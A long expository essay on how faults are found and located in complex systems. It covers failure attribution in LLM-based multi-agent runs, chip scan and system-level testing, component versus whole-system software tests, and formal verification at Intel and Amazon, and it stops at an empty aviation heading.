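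Later methods do much better. The methods in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first work out which earlier steps each step took information from. A language model then uses these links to examine how a mistake could have led to the final answer. The table gives their results on Who&When. It counts each of the 184 runs equally, which raises the 2025 figure for finding the faulty step to 16%.

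| Study | Language model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of three methods | GPT-4o | 53% | 16% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69% | 45% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 46% |
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 72% | 53% |

The conditions differed. For example, Luo and colleagues gave their model the right answer to each task, while Liao and colleagues did not. But Liao and colleagues used the same language model as the 2025 study, so much of the improvement must come from the method.

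The advantage is smaller if a developer needs only the right area of the log. Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 53% of runs, compared with 18% when the same model read the whole log. Within three steps, the figures were 72% and 69%. Three steps is a wide margin for the 126 runs by automatically assembled teams, which average about nine steps. Long runs remain difficult. On another benchmark, with 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, Luo and colleagues' best result was 24% for the exact step and 36% within five steps.

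### Is there a single right answer?

Some of the disagreement between methods and labels may be due to wrong labels. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of the Who&When cases from the logs provided, which show what each agent wrote but not everything it received. They built their own set of 220 failures with complete records. A language model found the right step in 17% of these cases when given only the agents' outputs, 30% when given the full records, and 33% when it could also rerun the system from a chosen step to check suspected faults.

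Chen and colleagues also assign blame differently. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent accepts it, they blame the fact-checking agent, because the team could still have recovered until then. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent is to blame if correcting its mistake would have made the run succeed. Both answers are reasonable, and a developer might well want to change both agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites other studies that question whether labelling a single step makes sense in many cases.

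The cause of a failure may lie outside the agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the Who&When benchmark crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the program running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had given. The benchmark attributes 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. Those agents may have made mistakes too, but correcting those mistakes would not necessarily have prevented the crash.

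Wang and colleagues also had a language model trace the origins of 95 failures, 88 of them from Who&When. In 68 runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 60 of these no agent acted on it. In 37 of the Who&When runs, the model placed the origin earlier than the human label, often in a plan or list of facts that a later step relied on. The researchers have so far checked by hand only the 11 runs in which the model placed the origin later than the human label, so these figures are tentative. If they hold, a second agent assigned to look for contradictions in the log might catch many mistakes before the run fails.

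### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can avoid arguments about the labels by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose makers took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept only those that then failed. This gave them 12,326 failures with known causes. On 300 of the text-based runs, Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80% of cases, compared with 53% on the original benchmark.

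Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones because their wording can reveal them without any tracing of causes. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple program to pick out the faulty step from its wording alone. It scored each step separately, so it could not check whether one step contradicted another. In the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agents' reasoning, it found 95% to 100% of the errors. On a different benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors, a similar program found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, a language model that could read the earlier steps, found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones.

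Not every method with a high score necessarily uses such clues. When Xu and Gao reworded the faulty steps, the two language models they tested did about as well as before. But as Pearson and colleagues found with ordinary programs, success on artificial faults is a poor guide to success on real ones.

A more direct way to find a cause is to change one thing and run the system again. *CARE* (2026), which describes a method for improving customer-service agents, recommends replaying a failure while varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If the replays cannot isolate the cause, the method records it as unknown. Recording a guess instead could lead developers to train a model to work around a broken tool and leave the tool unrepaired. Even if a replay succeeds with another model, finding what went wrong inside the first one requires access to its internals.

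## Testing components separately: what it catches and what it misses

Component tests make faults easier to locate, and errors are less likely to be masked before they reach the output being checked. But a part can pass every test on its own and still cause a failure when combined with others.

The history of computer chip testing shows both the benefits and the limits of testing components separately. Chipmakers started with whole-system tests, mostly replaced them with tests of small sections of circuit, and later brought whole-system tests back as an extra step.

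### Too many inputs to try

A digital chip receives ones and zeros on its input pins and produces others on its output pins. For a small circuit, a tester can apply every combination of inputs and compare the outputs with those of a working circuit. But each extra input doubles the number of combinations. With 64 inputs there are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

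*Structural testing of digital circuits* (Kreuwels, 1975) used the example of 64 inputs, which was already not unusual for a large chip. The calculation assumes that the output depends only on the current input. Most large chips have memory, so a complete test would also have to cover sequences of inputs, which would take even longer.

Kreuwels pointed out that testing a circuit on every possible input does far more than anyone needs. Engineers can build the same function in many ways from gates, the tiny circuits that compute AND, OR and similar operations. Each version has its own possible faults, and trying every input would reveal any fault, in any version, that changes the function. A manufacturer makes only one version, so it needs only tests for that version's possible faults. Choosing those tests requires knowledge of the circuit's structure, so Kreuwels called them structural tests.

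### Stuck-at faults

Engineers usually list a circuit's possible faults by supposing that one wire is stuck at 0 or 1, whatever signal it should carry. A broken connection or a short circuit can have this effect. According to the engineer Anne Meixner, the consensus is that R. D. Eldred first used this "stuck-at" model in a 1959 paper.

Suppose a circuit has three inputs, a, b and c. One gate computes a AND b, and another combines the result with c using OR. The circuit has five wires: the three inputs, the output and the link between the gates. Each can be stuck at 0 or 1, which gives ten possible faults.

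If the link is stuck at 0, the tester can expose this only by setting a and b to 1, so that the link should carry a 1, and c to 0, because if c is 1, the output is 1 whatever the link carries. A test reveals a software fault only under similar conditions.

Four of the eight possible inputs are enough to detect all ten faults.

| a | b | c | Correct output | Faults that change the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
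| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | a, b, link or output stuck at 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | a, c, link or output stuck at 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | b, c, link or output stuck at 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | c or output stuck at 0 |

The reduction in tests is much greater in large circuits, because the number of stuck-at faults grows only in proportion to the number of wires. Kreuwels estimated that a circuit with a thousand gates needs between a few hundred and a few thousand tests. At a million tests per second, these take at most a few milliseconds.

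Kreuwels's program chose the tests by looking for a path from each wrong value to an output, and for inputs that would keep the path open. Sometimes no such path exists because part of the circuit is redundant, and then no test of the outputs can detect the fault. In a new circuit, such redundancy usually meant the designer had made a mistake, so the program could find some design faults before anyone built the chip.

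### Making the inside of a chip visible

Memory inside the chip was harder to deal with. Suppose a chip contains a 64-bit counter that goes up by one at each clock tick. The highest bit first changes after 2⁶³ ticks. At a billion ticks per second, a tester who could only let the chip run would wait 292 years to find out whether that bit works.

Scan design lets the tester set and read the chip's internal state directly. The chip stores each bit of this state in a small circuit called a flip-flop. In test mode the flip-flops form a chain, and each passes its bit to the next at every clock tick. The tester feeds a pattern of bits into one end, switches the chip to normal operation for one tick, and shifts the result out at the other end. For the counter, the tester would load a 0 followed by 63 ones, let the clock tick once, and check for a 1 followed by 63 zeros. The whole test takes about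 130 ticks.

UMBC's lecture slides *Design for Testability and Scan* credit Williams and Angell with proposing scan in 1973. Edward Eichelberger and Thomas Williams of IBM described another version in *A Logic Design Structure for LSI Testability* (1977). Scan design later spread from IBM to the whole industry, according to the Computer History Museum's *Eichelberger, Edward B. oral history* (2014).

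Scan turns a test of the whole chip into many component tests. The tester can set the inputs and read the outputs of the gates between one set of flip-flops and the next, so those gates can be tested as a small circuit without memory. According to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, scan gives a chip with a million flip-flops roughly a million points where the tester can control and observe the circuit, while adding only about 1% to 5% to the number of gates. A failed test also helps to locate the defect, because each wrong bit comes from a small section of the chip.

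The software that generates these tests works from the chip's design and needs no information about the chip's purpose. The tests can therefore show that a chip matches its design, but not that the design is right. If an engineer designed a counter that skipped a number by mistake, every chip made correctly to that design would pass.

### How many defective chips get through

In 1981, Williams and N. C. Brown published a formula for the share of shipped chips that are defective. Nakamura, Savir and Fujiwara (2005), in *Defect Level vs. Yield and Fault Coverage*, explain how it works. Suppose a chip has n possible faults, and each occurs independently with probability p. The yield, Y, is the share of chips that come off the production line with no fault:

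Y = (1 − p)ⁿ

The fault coverage, T, is the share of possible faults that the tests detect. A chip that passes has none of those, but it can still have any of the other n(1 − T). The probability that it has at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^(n(1 − T)) = 1 − Y^(1 − T)

With a yield of 90% and a coverage of 95%, this is 1 − 0.9^0.05, or about 0.53%, so about 5,250 of every million chips that pass are defective. The table gives the number for other values.

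| Fault coverage | Defective chips per million shipped, 90% yield | Defective chips per million shipped, 50% yield |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 90% | 10,500 | 67,000 |
| 95% | 5,250 | 34,100 |
| 99% | 1,050 | 6,900 |
| 99.9% | 105 | 690 |

The formula can be too pessimistic because defects tend to cluster, as de Sousa (2000) explains in *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect*. A bad chip often has several faults, so the tests are more likely to catch at least one.

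It can also be too optimistic, because T counts only the kinds of fault that someone has thought to model. For example, tests that cover every stuck-at fault may still miss a signal that arrives slightly too late. Engineers also generate tests for slow signals, but these faults are harder to cover. Bernardi's slides *Advances in System-Level Test* give figures for a car chip with about 20 million gates. Its structural tests covered 99.21% of possible stuck-at faults but only 89.65% of possible slow-signal faults, which left more than four million slow-signal faults untested.

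Many chips contain circuits for testing themselves, and these can be defective too, since they are made on the same production line as the rest of the chip. Nakamura and colleagues consider a chip with 90% yield whose self-test circuits take up 5% of its area. The coverage is 95% if these circuits work and 40% if they don't. Allowing for defects in the test circuits raises the estimated number of defective chips among those that pass from 5,254 to 5,569 per million.

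### Why chip makers brought back whole-system tests

Many chip makers now run a system-level test after the structural tests. They mount the chip on a board that imitates the finished product and run ordinary software on it, such as an operating system and a few demanding programs. If the software crashes or runs incorrectly, the chip fails the test.

In *Exploring the Mysteries of System-Level Test*, Polian, Anders and colleagues (2020) discuss why system-level testing finds defects that structural tests miss. Some defects don't match any of the standard fault models. For example, random variation in manufacturing can make some transistors unusually slow. The delays add up along a path, and the signal may arrive too late only at the low voltages that phones use to save power.

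Other defects occur where test-generating software performs badly, such as at the boundary between two areas of a chip that run on different clocks. Manufacturers also leave out some structural tests to save time or memory in the test equipment.

The remaining defects appear only when parts of the chip work together. Polian and colleagues mention cases in which a defective connection failed only when the temperature difference between two modules exceeded a threshold. Testing either module alone would be unlikely to produce that difference.

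System-level tests are expensive because they take several minutes per chip, much longer than the earlier tests, and need special equipment. Some manufacturers test every chip this way while a product is new and yields are low, then test only a sample. Others, including makers of advanced phone processors, continue to test every chip.

Nobody has a good measure of how thorough system-level tests are, because engineers would have to simulate billions of clock cycles for every possible fault to calculate the tests' fault coverage. The tests are also poor at locating defects, because a crash may come millions of cycles after the first error. Polian and colleagues say it is virtually impossible to confirm the cause of most failures that only system-level tests find. Engineers can't easily design a structural test to catch the same defect earlier without knowing its cause.

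They therefore add system-level tests to structural ones and do not seriously consider replacing the structural tests. In one of Bernardi's examples, a module for a car's data network had 35,966 possible slow-signal faults. Structural tests covered 89.38% of them, and adding system-level tests raised this to 90.89%, an increase of about 540 faults.

The two kinds of test also catch many of the same defects. Appello, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *System-Level Test*, report that two companies used results from about 20 million automotive chips to look for savings where the tests overlap. Manufacturers can also save money by predicting from early measurements which chips are likely to be bad and giving only those the system-level test. Polian and colleagues cite a study of 230,000 chips in which this selection cut testing costs by up to 7% for a production lot.

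### Wrong answers in data centres

Even with both kinds of test, too many defective chips reach customers. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 per million of the chips in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that the manufacturers' tests missed, compared with the 100 to 500 per million that the industry expects. Some of these chips were defective from the start, while others had a weakness that got worse in use.

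About 1,000 chips per million can cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but gives a wrong result. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 types of machine. At the average rate, a job using 10,000 chips would include about ten that could corrupt data, unless someone had already found and removed them.

*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) gives an example from Meta, Facebook's owner. A processor calculated 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156.24, which caused rows to go missing from a database. The processor reported no error, so the first sign of trouble was in the application. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) say in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* that it can take engineers months to trace such a problem to its source.

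Among processors known to corrupt data, the median one gave about one wrong output per 1,200 hours of checking. Mitra and colleagues consider this frequent, because radiation causes errors much less often. But if errors came at a steady rate, a five-minute system-level test would have only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of catching one.

Google found most of its defective machines only after putting them into use. For one common type of server, a few days of testing before use found 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found another 29%, and checks that users had built into important software found 10%. Signs such as suspicious crashes revealed the remaining 49%.

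Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the manufacturers for analysis, choosing those that seem most worth studying. The table shows what the manufacturers found.

| Result | Share of returned chips |
|---|---|
| Could not reproduce the problem | 36% |
| Failed a test that the chip had passed when new | 29% |
| Found a gap in the tests and closed it | 18% |
| Found a gap but could not close it | 10% |
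| Chip damaged on the way | 7% |

Mitra and colleagues see little evidence that scan tests would miss these chips if engineers used better test patterns at the right voltages and temperatures, so they do not conclude that structural tests have reached their limit. They recommend running such tests in data centres, where tests can run for much longer than in a factory.

They are more sceptical of system-level tests. At times these tests found fewer and fewer new defects, which made them seem thorough, but further system-level tests then found many more. Finding fewer new defects may therefore mean only that one set of tests has found all it can.

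However, Mitra and colleagues also want better ways to diagnose a chip directly from how the whole system behaves. Manufacturers often can't run a customer's full software, so they repeat their own tests, which the chip may pass again. The blog Computer Architecture Today shows data from the network equipment maker Cisco in which engineers blamed the wrong chip up to 60% of the time.

Google uses operating system crashes to find faulty processor cores, the units that run programs. A hardware defect usually affects only one of a processor's cores and can cause crashes in many different functions, while a software fault is more likely to crash the same function repeatedly. Google therefore flags a core if it accounts for at least 80% of a machine's crashes within 30 days, with at least five crashes in three or more different functions. Further tests showed that over 70% of the flagged cores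 silently corrupted data and fewer than 10% were false alarms, while the rest were unclear. Whole-system behaviour can thus identify a faulty core, but finding the defect inside it takes more work.

### Faulty code and missing code

Two studies of software failures seem to disagree about how much component tests can achieve. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in Cassandra, HBase, Redis and two parts of Hadoop. These programs store or process large amounts of data across many computers and are designed to keep working when a computer fails.

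Some of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost data or could not use the system. Yuan and colleagues found that simple tests of error-handling code could have prevented most of these, even if the tester did not understand the system's design.

Component tests suit error-handling code because whole-system tests rarely run it. Suppose a program has code to handle a full disk. A tester working with the complete system would have to fill a disk at the right moment to run that code. In a component test, a few lines of code can replace the disk and always return a "disk full" error, so the error-handling code runs every time.

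Testers could also have reproduced almost all of the 198 failures with three computers or fewer, without a full-sized installation. Yuan and colleagues turned some of the common mistakes into three rules and wrote a program called Aspirator that searches code for violations without running it.

*Component Testing Is Not Enough* (Eldh, Punnekkat and colleagues, 2007) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The researchers studied part of a large telecommunications system at Ericsson, where testers and customers had filed 4,769 failure reports between 2003 and 2006. They selected 362 reports they could link to specific code corrections. They then removed duplicates and problems with other causes, such as hardware, and set aside 39 cases they could not classify. This left 170 software failures, which they traced to 204 faults.

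The most common fault was missing code, such as a case the program did not handle (78 of the 204 faults). Unnecessary code accounted for another 17. Together, these two types made up 95 of the 204 faults, slightly short of the majority that Eldh and colleagues describe, though they did make up a majority of the failures (90 of 170).

They argue that developers could not have found such faults by testing their own components, because they did not know enough about the surrounding system to realise that code was missing. The faults first became visible when the components ran together. About a third of the corrections involved more than one file, and one involved 25.

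The study cannot show how many faults component tests catch, because developers usually fixed the faults they found without reporting them. The sample therefore contains mostly faults that had escaped the developers' own tests. Of the 78 cases of missing code, 50 required a change to only one file. Component tests might have caught some of these if the specification had mentioned the missing case. Eldh and colleagues also say that better component tests in 2005 greatly improved the software. Before then, most fault reports came from customers and other teams, but afterwards most came from within the organisation that developed the software.

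Yuan and colleagues' sample has a similar bias, since it includes only failures that reached users. But the studies are compatible. A developer who has written error-handling code knows that the error can happen and can test the code, while many of the developers at Ericsson apparently did not know that a case existed. A component test can compare code with its specification, but it can't easily reveal omissions in the specification.

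### Parts that work but do not fit together

Pretschner and Gregor distinguish two kinds of fault that can make correct parts fail together. The connection between the parts might lose or delay messages, or the design might be at fault because the parts rely on conflicting assumptions. Pretschner and Gregor consider design faults more common in systems made only of software.

One program may send data as XML while another expects JSON. If neither specification says which format to use, both programs meet their specifications and neither is more at fault. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one part of the system supplied figures in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds.

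Some failures occur only when parts interact. Pretschner and Gregor describe automatic cruise controls that respond a little too strongly when the car in front slows down. If each car in a line brakes 10% harder than the one in front, the twentieth car behind the leader brakes almost seven times as hard as the leader, and a traffic jam can form for no visible reason. A test with a single car would not show this. They argue that the mistake is in the requirements, which cover the car but not the traffic around it.

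### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in December 1999, probably because of how its legs and software interacted. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs was supposed to detect the landing so that the software could switch off the engines. But the sensors could give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent.

The software stored this signal and acted on it when it began checking for a landing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*, investigators believed the engines stopped about 130 feet (40 metres) above the ground and the lander hit the surface at about 50 miles per hour (80 km/h).

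The JPL Special Review Board's official *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives this as the most probable cause. The evidence came from later tests, because the lander sent back no data that could confirm the cause. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* therefore notes that other causes remain possible.

The sensors responded to movement and the software responded to the sensors, much as their designers intended. But the software's requirements did not include the false signals, so the programmers did not make the software ignore them. Testing the software against those requirements would not have revealed the problem.

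A whole-system test should have revealed the fault. Before launch, Lockheed Martin, which built the Polar Lander, unfolded its legs in a full-scale test, but the sensors gave no signals because a design mistake had left them wrongly wired. The company corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test, according to a Spaceflight Now report based on comments by Thomas Young, who led a separate review. When engineers tested a similar lander in January 2000, the sensors gave false signals in four out of five attempts. If the Polar Lander's legs behaved the same way, repeating the test once would have had about an 80% chance of exposing the fault.

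### When component results carry over to the whole

Pretschner and Gregor use logic to describe when correct parts make a correct system. Let S₁ and S₂ be the specifications of two parts, and S the specification of the whole. The system is correct if:

- each part meets its own specification;
- S₁ and S₂ together guarantee S;
- the connection between the parts works as the designers assumed.

Component tests provide evidence only that each part meets its specification. These results apply to the whole system only if the specifications fully describe how the parts affect each other, including the format and units of the data they exchange, how often it arrives and what happens if it is late. For physical parts, the specifications must also cover effects such as heat and vibration. The lander's specifications would have had to describe what the sensors do while the legs are unfolding.

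Complete specifications of this kind are rare. Pretschner and Gregor suggest that testers instead work from a list of mismatches that have caused trouble before, such as different units, number ranges or time limits. Testers using such a list would have caught the Climate Orbiter fault, but the list can't include kinds of mismatch that nobody has seen yet.

Component tests must also use the inputs each part will receive from the others. Suppose a part fails on 10% of unusual inputs and never on ordinary ones. If 1% of its test inputs are unusual, it fails one test in 1,000. But if the part before it sends unusual inputs half the time, it will fail in 5% of uses, 50 times as often as in the tests. Ariane 5 had a similar problem with software reused from Ariane 4.

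Unrealistic inputs can also make a good part fail a test. Scan tests can put a chip into states it would never reach in normal use, and Bernardi warns that this can make the tests too strict, particularly for slow signals. The manufacturer may then throw away chips that would have worked.

If the specifications are complete and the test inputs realistic, engineers can combine the components' test results to put an upper limit on the system's failure rate. Suppose a system needs ten parts, and each fails in no more than 0.1% of uses. The system then fails in no more than 1% of uses, even if the parts' failures are not independent.

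Engineers may not know what inputs a part will receive until they run it with the others. They can record the data that passes between parts in a whole-system test and use it in later component tests. But if someone changes one part, it may start to send different data to the next part, and the next part's old test results may no longer apply even though that part hasn't changed. To cover every possible input, engineers would have to prove from the design that no part can send data the next part cannot handle.

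## Verifying the design instead of sampling behaviour

Tests examine a sample of a system's possible behaviour, whereas verifying the design can cover all of it. Verification can therefore find faults with triggers that no tester would think of, but its result applies only to the property someone wrote down.

### How a proof covers every input

Suppose a function returns the size of a number without its sign:

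```
if (x < 0)
    return -x;
else
    return x;
```

The proof must show that the result is never negative. If x is zero or more, the function returns x, which is not negative. If x is below zero, it returns −x, which is positive. Every whole number falls into one of these two cases, so the proof is complete.

However, computers usually store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. With 32 bits, the lowest number is −2,147,483,648 and the highest is 2,147,483,647, so the opposite of the lowest number doesn't fit. Given the lowest number, the function in Java returns it unchanged, so the result is negative. The proof, which is correct for mathematical whole numbers, therefore doesn't hold for the numbers the computer stores.

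A proof based on the computer's arithmetic needs a third case for the lowest number. The proof fails in that case, so the programmer can see exactly which input causes the failure. If the programmer changes the function to return the highest number for that input, three cases are enough to prove the property. The table compares this proof with testing.

| Method | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |
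|---|---|---|
| Random tests for a 95% chance of trying the lowest number | 12.9 billion | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Tests to try every number | 4.3 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Cases in the proof | 3 | 3 |

An experienced tester would try the lowest number deliberately. The proof finds the problem even if nobody has thought of it.

Proofs can also cover endless sequences of inputs. Suppose a thermostat's target starts at 20 °C, two buttons move it up or down by one degree, and the program ignores any press that would take it below 5 or above 30. There are over a million sequences of just 20 presses. To prove that the target stays between 5 and 30, an engineer only needs to show that it starts in that range and that no single press can take it out. A property that is true at the start and that every step preserves is called an inductive invariant.

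A model checker automates this kind of work. It starts from a description of the system, works out every state the system can reach, and checks the property in each one. The thermostat's target has only 26 reachable states. If the checker finds a violation, it prints the steps that lead to it. Large systems have too many states to list, so engineers usually check a simplified model, perhaps with three computers instead of thousands.

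### Replacing tests at Intel

Intel has concentrated on proving its arithmetic circuits correct since 1994, when a fault made some Pentium processors divide incorrectly. At first it used proofs in addition to a full set of tests. For the Core i7, its engineers used proofs as the main check on the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out calculations (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*).

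The cluster performs more than 2,700 different basic operations, and a single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. Simulating the whole chip before manufacture was so slow that all the simulation a large group of servers could do amounted to a few minutes of running the real processor.

Kaivola and colleagues mostly used symbolic simulation, in which a wire carries a formula instead of a 0 or a 1. If the inputs to an AND gate are a and b, its output is the formula "a and b", which covers all four input combinations in one run. They compared the circuit's output formulas with a specification of each operation. For the control circuits, they wrote an inductive invariant with about 800 parts.

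The work took about 20 person-years, similar to or slightly more than a normal testing team's effort. The engineers still ran simple tests early on and a moderate number of harder ones. They dropped the largest stage of testing, in which engineers list every interesting situation and run random inputs until they have covered most of those situations.

Three faults in the cluster reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other cluster. Tests of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of these five faults to incorrect specifications and two to unfinished verification work. In one case, the circuit and its specification both contained material from an earlier project and lacked the same planned change, so they matched. In another, the cluster correctly followed the protocol for communicating with the memory cluster, but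 the protocol itself led to the wrong result.

The comparison was not controlled. Execution clusters suit symbolic simulation unusually well, and the team could reuse methods and code from several earlier processors. Still, Intel used the method on a commercial product with a deadline, and the method did at least as well as testing.

The proofs also covered only the properties that Intel had chosen. After researchers revealed in 2018 that programs could steal data through the Spectre and Meltdown weaknesses in processors, Intel engineers used symbolic simulation to look for data leaks. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) reported finding previously unknown potential leaks in the execution cluster. Years of proofs that the cluster calculated correctly had not revealed these leaks, because a circuit can give the right answer and still leak data.

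### Random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. A fault in the compiler can make a correct program behave wrongly. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with random programs. To deal with the oracle problem, they gave each program to several compilers and compared the results. If one result differed from the others, they suspected that compiler. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, although this could have happened, as it did with separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

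In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown faults. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert was no exception, but its faults were in different places:

- Six mistranslations came from the front end, the stage that first reads the program, which the developers had not verified.
- Two faults came from a gap in the description of the processor. It didn't mention that a certain number had to fit in 16 bits, so the proof allowed numbers that were too large. Another program, the assembler, caught them.
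- There were also a handful of crashes.

In the other compilers, many of the faults were in the middle stages, which rewrite a program to make it faster. Each rewrite is safe only under certain conditions, and the most common mistake was checking those conditions incorrectly. Yang and colleagues found no such faults in CompCert, whose checks have machine-checked proofs. After the developers extended the proofs to more of the front end, the researchers found no mistranslations in the new version. By then they had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert.

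This is unusually good evidence that proof works, because the testers had no part in the proofs and were trying to break the compiler. The same testing method had quickly found faults in every commercial compiler they tried.

### Checking designs at Amazon

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage on a huge scale, began using formal models in 2011, mostly in a language called TLA+. They write a short description of the design and use a model checker to explore what could happen when computers fail or messages arrive late. They do not usually prove anything about the finished code.

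The table in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) shows what they found in six components.

| Component | Lines in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 storage: network algorithm | 804 | 2 faults, and more in proposed improvements |
| S3 storage: moving data between computers | 645 | 1 fault, and another in the first attempt to fix it |
| DynamoDB database: copying data | 939 | 3 faults |
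| EBS storage: managing volumes | 102 | 3 faults |
| Lock manager: data structure | 223 | None found, but 1 missed |
| Lock manager: copying data | 318 | 1 fault |

One of the DynamoDB faults could have lost customers' data, but only after a sequence of at least 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive tests had all missed it. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, the 2015 version of the paper, reports that the engineer who found the fault was convinced that more reviews and tests would not have caught it.

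The engineers missed a fault in the lock manager that could stop it from making progress. They had checked that it never did anything wrong, but not that it would eventually act.

AWS engineers at all levels learned TLA+ well enough to get useful results in two to three weeks. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many others still found it difficult, so AWS turned to P, a language closer to ordinary programming, which it has developed further since 2019. The S3 team used P to check a major redesign that guarantees customers always read the latest version of their data. Another team used P and TLA+ to check a faster way for the Aurora database to confirm a change, using 1.5 network round trips instead of 2.

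AWS also proves properties of code where a fault would threaten security. Examples include Cedar, a language for deciding who can access what, and the part of Firecracker that separates customers' programs from the computer they share. Brooker and Desai work for AWS and don't say how many faults each method found, so their account shows what AWS considers worth paying for rather than how much safer its systems became.

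### The outage of October 2025

On 19 October 2025, a fault in DynamoDB started an outage that disrupted many AWS services for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the program that keeps the database's internet addresses up to date. Three copies of this program run independently so that the system can keep working if one fails.

Each copy takes the latest plan, checks that it is newer than the one in use, and applies it to a list of addresses. That night, one copy made the check but was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones. The first copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the second deleted that plan because it was so old. This left the database with no address, and the automatic system could not repair the fault.

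Model checkers are good at finding faults like this, which depend on the exact order of events. But Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team said in a talk that AWS had no formal model of this system (Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, automatic transcript). Engineers wrote one afterwards and found that the original design was correct, but the code had gradually drifted away from it. Howard therefore said that a model from the start would not necessarily have prevented the outage.

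AWS already had a tool, PObserve, that compares records of a running system with its formal model. Brooker and Desai present it as a way to connect the design to the code. After the outage, engineers also used an AI assistant to compare the new model with the code that was running that day. The comparison found the differences that caused the failure and some harmless ones that came from simplifications in the model.

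The rest of the outage involved a problem that formal models handle less well. After the database recovered, the system that manages AWS's servers had so much work waiting that tasks expired before it could finish them, and it kept returning them to the queue. Engineers had to limit new work and restart parts of the system. Newcombe and colleagues had written in 2014 that they knew of no practical way to predict such overloads with a formal model, because no single step breaks a rule. AWS now uses simulations to study them, but Brooker and Desai say the available tools are at an early stage.

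### Faults in verified systems

To find out what proofs leave uncovered, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for faults in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three coordinate data across several computers. The researchers found 16 faults:

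| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces |
| Tools that run the proof checker | 3 | A tool reported success after the checker had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification allowed the system to carry out the same request twice |

None of the faults they found were in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, even though the researchers looked specifically for faults there. They found 12 protocol faults in one year's fault reports for four widely used systems without such proofs. The two groups are too different to compare directly, because the verified systems were small research prototypes. But the result matches the one for CompCert, where testers found faults only in parts the proof didn't cover.

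The fault in IronFleet's specification had not caused a failure, because the code ignored repeated requests. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off this protection, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider the specification faulty, because they understood its main guarantee differently.

The faulty tool was more alarming because, if the proof checker crashed, it accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. An incompatible library supplied with IronFleet made the checker crash.

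Ordinary tests can find many of these faults. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for the places where the proof's coverage ends, and these detected 13 of the 16. Some tests sent duplicate or incomplete messages, and others gave the checker a false statement to see whether it rejected it. They also deliberately added faults to the code and checked whether verification failed, which tests the specification in the same way that adding faults to a program tests its test suite.

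Intel did something similar by turning the assumptions in its proofs into automatic checks, which it ran during simulations of the whole chip. These checks led to many corrections. *Industrial Use of TLA+* reports that in a separate Intel project, only one fault in the verified areas had reached a manufactured chip. The engineers had accepted an unfounded claim that two parts of the design would never interact.

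### Tests and proofs in aviation software

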